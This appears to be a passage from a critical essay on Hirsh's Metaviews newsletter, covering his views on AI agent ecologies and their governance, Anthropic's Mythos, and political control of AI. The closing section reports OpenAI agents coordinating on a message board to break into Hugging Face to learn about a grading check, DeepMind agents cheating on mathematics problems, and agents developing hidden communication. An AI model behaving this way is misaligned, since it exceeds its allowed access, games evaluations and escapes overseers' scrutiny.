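Five days later Hirsh published two more manifestos in issue 30, on effective accelerationism. He presented them as findings from research into groups that appeared to be resisting the movement. The first group, the Collective Wisdom Initiative, is described as a "covert movement" supposedly known only from rumours until its manifesto surfaced. A picture shows a gathering in Harlem. The manifesto gradually reveals that it is a joke. It compares democracy to a potluck supper, asks for AI "with a side of ethics", and follows each joke with a sober explanation, such as a promise to weigh the long-term risks of new technology. At the end the Eco Punks Gazette invites readers to a digital headquarters that "exists exclusively in your imagination"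 and asks them to bring snacks.

Activists and artists have long announced movements as if they already existed, to see whether anyone would join. The second group in the issue, the Cultures of Care Network, shows how this might work. Hirsh describes its members, its local nodes and its own ten-point programme without joking, and never says whether it is real. He names no founder and asks readers to join by starting a local chapter, after which "we will reach out to you". The network was probably fictional, but it would have become real if enough readers had started chapters.

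This is clever, but it requires careful reading. Anyone who stops before the end, or gets the page second-hand from a search engine or a chatbot, could believe in a secret society. Even someone who reads every word about the Cultures of Care Network can't be sure whether it is real. The previous December, the Gazette had called it manipulative for an agency not to make clear to buyers that its Instagram model was made up. It matters that nobody was selling anything here. Still, it is odd that Hirsh published an account of a made-up covert movement eight months before he blamed hidden decision-making for conspiracy theories.

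### His own use of AI

Hirsh is open about using AI for research. A note at the top of Metaviews' *293* (2026) says that the company is "actively building and deploying agents" and that readers should expect an erratic publishing schedule. The issue describes a method for anticipating climate catastrophe, adapted from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy's method lets an AI agent run experiments by itself and keep whatever improves a fixed measurement. In the Metaviews version, AI generates scenarios and people select and refine them, which makes AI "an engine of variation" rather than an oracle.

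Karpathy's agent gets a score after every attempt, but nobody can score a scenario for a disaster that hasn't happened, so the result depends on the judgement of whoever selects the scenarios. Scenario planners have always worked that way, and it can be useful, but it doesn't provide what the issue says matters most, a process that "cannot lie about what it finds".

He is less forthcoming about using AI for writing and illustration. Neither issue 293 nor issue 263, the Metaviews statement of purpose, says whether AI produces any of the text or pictures. The May and June editions of *Pressure Systems* have no byline and no note on who or what writes the summaries. Metaviews offers "agentic systems" for hire, according to its *Start Here*, but that isn't evidence that AI wrote the digest.

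Hirsh and his colleagues also like to play with authorship. Issue 22 credits a song to a dog named Leon, and Hirsh opened the Doctorow episode by announcing that he was recording "in front of an automated audience". No one will believe that a dog wrote a song, but an unsigned summary that wrongly links Grok to a riot in Belfast might fool readers, and they can't tell whether a hurried editor or a machine made the mistake. Metaviews now sells briefings on AI under the slogan "Who Do You Trust?", and it could help readers decide whether to trust its own digest by adding a line under each edition that says who or what wrote it.

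## What does he make of AI agents, and who does he think should govern them?

Hirsh gave his fullest account of AI agents in early March 2026, in issue 288 of his newsletter, Metaviews' *The Ecology of Intelligence*. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Hirsh and his colleagues had spent a few weeks adding experimental features to several websites, and he had come to think the websites themselves no longer mattered much. He describes the change as a move from tools to agents, then to networks, and then to "ecologies".

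### From tools to ecologies

Each experiment began as a tool, a page with a simple interface that someone visits and uses. Hirsh then noticed that the features were "capabilities" that could move between sites, so a website was only where people happened to see them. From then on he calls them agents. This is a loose use of the word, because a search box can also move between sites, but it does nothing until somebody types in it. He doesn't say what any of the features could do unprompted.

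Hirsh observes that most agent software assumes one user surrounded by assistants. He wants a whole community to work with agents together, which would make the agents a shared network. Each member would have a personal agent that keeps their preferences, permissions and memory, and deals with specialised agents for them. For example, a farmer worried about drought would ask only her own agent, which might have one agent collect weather reports and sensor readings, another summarise them, a panel of models debate the summary, and another agent write a briefing.

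Hirsh thinks a network like this starts to resemble an ecology, such as a farm, where plants, microbes, animals and the farmer do different jobs and stability comes from how they interact. A farm suits his purpose better than a wild ecology because he wants people to govern the system, as a farmer does. But agents built on the same language model are likely to make the same mistakes, unlike microbes and cattle, which fail in different ways, so a panel of agents could agree on a wrong answer.

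Others were discussing similar ideas. A month earlier, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written about "agent ecologies" in a discussion of a social network for agents (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 443*). Later that March, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (James Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) proposed using what social scientists know about human teams to build hierarchy, division of labour and structured disagreement into groups of agents. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Holme (2026) admires their research but objects that the coming "collective superintelligence" is a story the AI industry tells and leading journals help to spread. Hirsh's claim is more modest, since he wants only to help a community think together, but issue 288 has no example of a question that the agents helped anyone answer.

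### The experiment in the group chat

Hirsh ends by asking "Who governs intelligence?", and he expects the answer to depend more and more on how people design these systems. Without governance, he writes, a swarm of agents "collapses into noise" and errors spread faster than anyone can correct them. He would make Metaviews the steward, "accountable to the broader community", with operational authority to keep the infrastructure and the agents running. People would keep what he calls epistemic authority, the right to judge which knowledge matters. Members could explore and contribute as long as they didn't destabilise the system.

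For now, the "stage" for all this is Metaviews' group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Hirsh doesn't name the agents in the chat, describe what members can ask of them, or say whether anyone has a personal agent yet. The chat is older than the plan. In Metaviews' *If You’re Reading This*, issue 263, he had described it as a place to argue in good faith, trade sources and test ideas, and told readers to apply by email. Metaviews therefore decides which people can join, and presumably which agents.

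Hirsh doesn't explain how the community would hold the steward to account. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider uses "implicit feudalism" to describe the unaccountable central control common online, even in small group chats. He proposes software that lets members add their own rules, such as one allowing a referendum to remove the chat's administrator. A newsletter's chat can probably do without elections, because anyone unhappy can leave. But Hirsh presents his experiment as a small version of something larger, and leaving gets harder as a network grows, as Doctorow had told him about Facebook.

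A reader asked under the post what would be the "first true failure mode" once agents began to coordinate in public. Hirsh had not replied there by May 2026. His closest answer is in issue 289 of Metaviews, *Building the Fleet for the Near Future* (2026), where he lists dependence on other people's infrastructure, opaque models, fragile connections between systems, security risks, and software that works today and breaks tomorrow. He doesn't say which he expects first.

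In Every's *Five AI Agents Walk Into a Group Chat*, a colleague asked for a system to govern how the agents should behave in different channels. Within minutes, two agents had independently written full specifications. Such duplication wastes a little computing and someone's reading time. Moltbook, a public social network for agents that appeared in early 2026, had worse problems. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, OpenClaw, the agent software behind it, is unsafe to use without serious technical expertise and oversight. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) thought people were probably posing as agents on Moltbook to troll one another.

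So the first public failure may be that nobody can tell who is speaking, or on whose behalf. That would be a problem for Hirsh's design, because its personal agents carry their owners' permissions. A much larger trial of a similar design was planned for that summer. Edge Esmeralda (2026), a month-long temporary village in California, promised each of its more than 500 attendees an OpenClaw agent that would introduce people to each other and negotiate over community decisions.

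### Who gets to build

Hirsh wants communities to govern agents that they have built themselves. In issue 289 he compares the large technology platforms to arks, which protect their passengers but don't let them steer, until the ark begins to resemble "a prison ship". He prefers a fleet of small vessels, with Metaviews as the shipyard, and thinks safety will come from "coordinated autonomy". Metaviews' *Hire Us* offers to build research agents and "a custom deliberation environment" for paying clients. Hirsh therefore has a commercial reason to tell organisations to leave the large platforms, though he was suspicious of them long before he had agents to sell.

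His confidence that anyone can now build a vessel goes back to issue 204 of Metaviews, *The Soft Coup of Vibe Coding* (June 2025). Vibe coding means making software by describing it to an AI, which writes the code. Hirsh was working on the Bakunin Bot, an open-source farm robot, at the time. He wrote that "the people writing the prompts are becoming the people writing reality," and argued that power was passing from people who could write code to people who could say what they wanted, including artists, activists, outlaws and organisers.

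Hirsh calls his examples "real and imagined" without saying which are which. In one, a mutual aid network builds an AI, trained on radical literature and disaster manuals, to organise supplies. In another, a prison abolition group makes a chatbot that answers questions about the justice system using the principles of transformative justice instead of legal doctrine. The chatbot could be useful for teaching, but people with upcoming court dates need to know the law.

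He was right that more people would be able to make software. In a New York Times essay that FlowingData quotes, the programmer Paul Ford wrote that he could teach a reader to make a complex web app in a few weeks. Professionals have also moved toward vibe coding. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) describes a "disturbing realization" that the two practices had started to converge in his own work.

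It is less clear that this amounts to a coup. Dash (2025), in *Vibe Coding*, calls the practice both "empowering and imprisoning", and Hirsh had seen both sides too. He warned that the model is often proprietary or trained on biased data and that the infrastructure is still centralised, and he said people should demand transparency and "shared stewardship". These warnings undercut his headline, because a coup replaces the people in charge. An activist whose app runs on a company's model still needs that company to keep the model available at a price she can pay. His fleet has the same weakness unless its builders run open models on their own machines.

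### Mythos and Project Glasswing

By April 2026 Hirsh was writing about Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had decided not to release to the public because it judged that the model's coding and reasoning abilities made general access a security risk. Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. Reis's *The Mythos Threshold* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners.

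Hirsh wrote in *Hormuz Closes, Mythos Opens* (Metaviews, issue 297) that an old order, which governed by controlling flows of oil, goods and information, was giving way to one that would govern through "control of insight", by knowing where a system will break before it does. He called Glasswing "a council" whose members would have software that AI constantly scans and repairs. Everyone else would make do with old devices and missing updates, so security would depend on class. The writer Om Malik, quoted by Reece (2026), similarly complained that the name Glasswing suggests transparency while the project is opaque.

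Hirsh and Anthropic agree on more than his tone suggests. He accepts that the partnership is "a necessary precaution" and that other developers will build similar models. They differ on why access is limited: Anthropic's stated reason is safety, whereas Hirsh argued in issue 297 that scarcity is part of what gives such systems their authority. But a day later, in issue 298, Metaviews' *Understanding What's Happening* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic would probably set a very high price to make malicious use too expensive, which is close to the company's own reason. Issue 298 was a plainer version for a reader named Judy, who had told him she didn't follow the argument. He announced that he would use "an LLM model with rougher edges" for it, so some of the wording may be the model's.

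Hirsh took Mythos's abilities largely on trust. He called its skill at hacking "purported" in issue 297, but a day later he told readers that it was finding flaws "that have existed for decades". He mentioned no outside test in either issue. Even after a flaw is found, someone has to repair the software and users have to install the repair.

The class divide is real but less strict than Hirsh suggests. When Microsoft or Google repairs a product, its ordinary customers get the repair too, and anyone can use Linux for free. The people left out are mainly those whose devices no longer receive updates, and Hirsh does mention them. The exclusivity also ended quickly. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The public got most of the model's capabilities, but Anthropic kept control over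 its most dangerous uses, and Hirsh was roughly right about that control.

Hirsh was too quick to dismiss governments. Issue 298 suggests that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's attack on Anthropic was "logical", because power like this outside the state's control threatens the state. Small Wars Journal reports that in February Hegseth had demanded unrestricted use of Claude, including for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and Anthropic had refused. CSIS's *Inside Anthropic's Standoff with the Pentagon* discusses two threats that followed. One was to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which is an odd way to bring Claude under state control because it would discourage the military from using it. The other was to invoke the Defense Production Act, which fits Hirsh's reading much better because the act lets the government direct private companies. Officials also seem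 to have kept some say over releases. When Claude Sonnet 5 came out later in 2026, Willison cited its weaker hacking skills to explain how Anthropic had released it "without being blocked by the US government".

### Losing control

Hirsh filed issues 297 and 298 under "Hacking", as he did "Howl at AI: The Acceleration of Complexity" two weeks later. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that Anthropic's leaders feared at the time that Mythos could harm cybersecurity and that advanced AI systems could escape human control. Hirsh wrote about the first fear at length but barely touched on the second.

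Hirsh writes in issue 298 that it is hard to tell "whether control is possible", and that the wealthy are deploying systems they don't understand. But he means control in the political sense, and soon returns to states, companies and the public. His remedy is "agentic literacy", an understanding of what agents can do, are doing and should be doing. He finds hope in the gap between what owners want from their models and what the models might do, because people could turn systems built to contain them towards "resistance and freedom". Researchers who worry about loss of control fear the same gap, because an agent could use it for something nobody wanted.

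In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in an operation that broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. The agents coordinated through a message board. MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises an investigation published by METR, a group that studies the risks of autonomous AI. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk spent six days at OpenAI studying roughly 1,300 transcripts. They found that the agents had broken in to learn about a check in the grading of their work, and that OpenAI never ran the check.

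OpenAI owned these agents and ran the systems they worked on, so it had all the operational authority Hirsh would give a steward. He could fairly reply that OpenAI neglected human judgement, and that he had warned of automation outpacing accountability. But issue 288 also tells members that they needn't understand the whole architecture. They talk to their agents, the agents talk to other agents, and "The swarm grows organically from there." People who rely on that arrangement could easily miss a message board. His later call for agentic literacy is better advice, though somebody would still have to read the agents' messages, limit which systems they can reach, and be able to shut them down.

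In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) expects more of this. He argues that more capable agents will find their own ways to communicate, which helps them act as a group and develop goals their makers didn't intend. Clark's company competes with OpenAI, so he isn't a neutral judge of its failures. However, the same issue of the newsletter describes a swarm of Google DeepMind agents that started cheating on mathematics problems, so the problem isn't limited to one developer.

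Hirsh's emphasis on power still helps explain the Hugging Face case. The METR investigators had to work on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI had the right to redact their report. They took no payment and said that nothing important to their conclusions was cut, but the public depended on the company's willingness to let them in. The transparency and auditing that Hirsh demanded in issue 204 would help with that. Changing who owns the agents would not by itself make them easier to control, because a farmers' cooperative running the same swarm would have the same difficulty controlling it, probably with fewer people to watch it.
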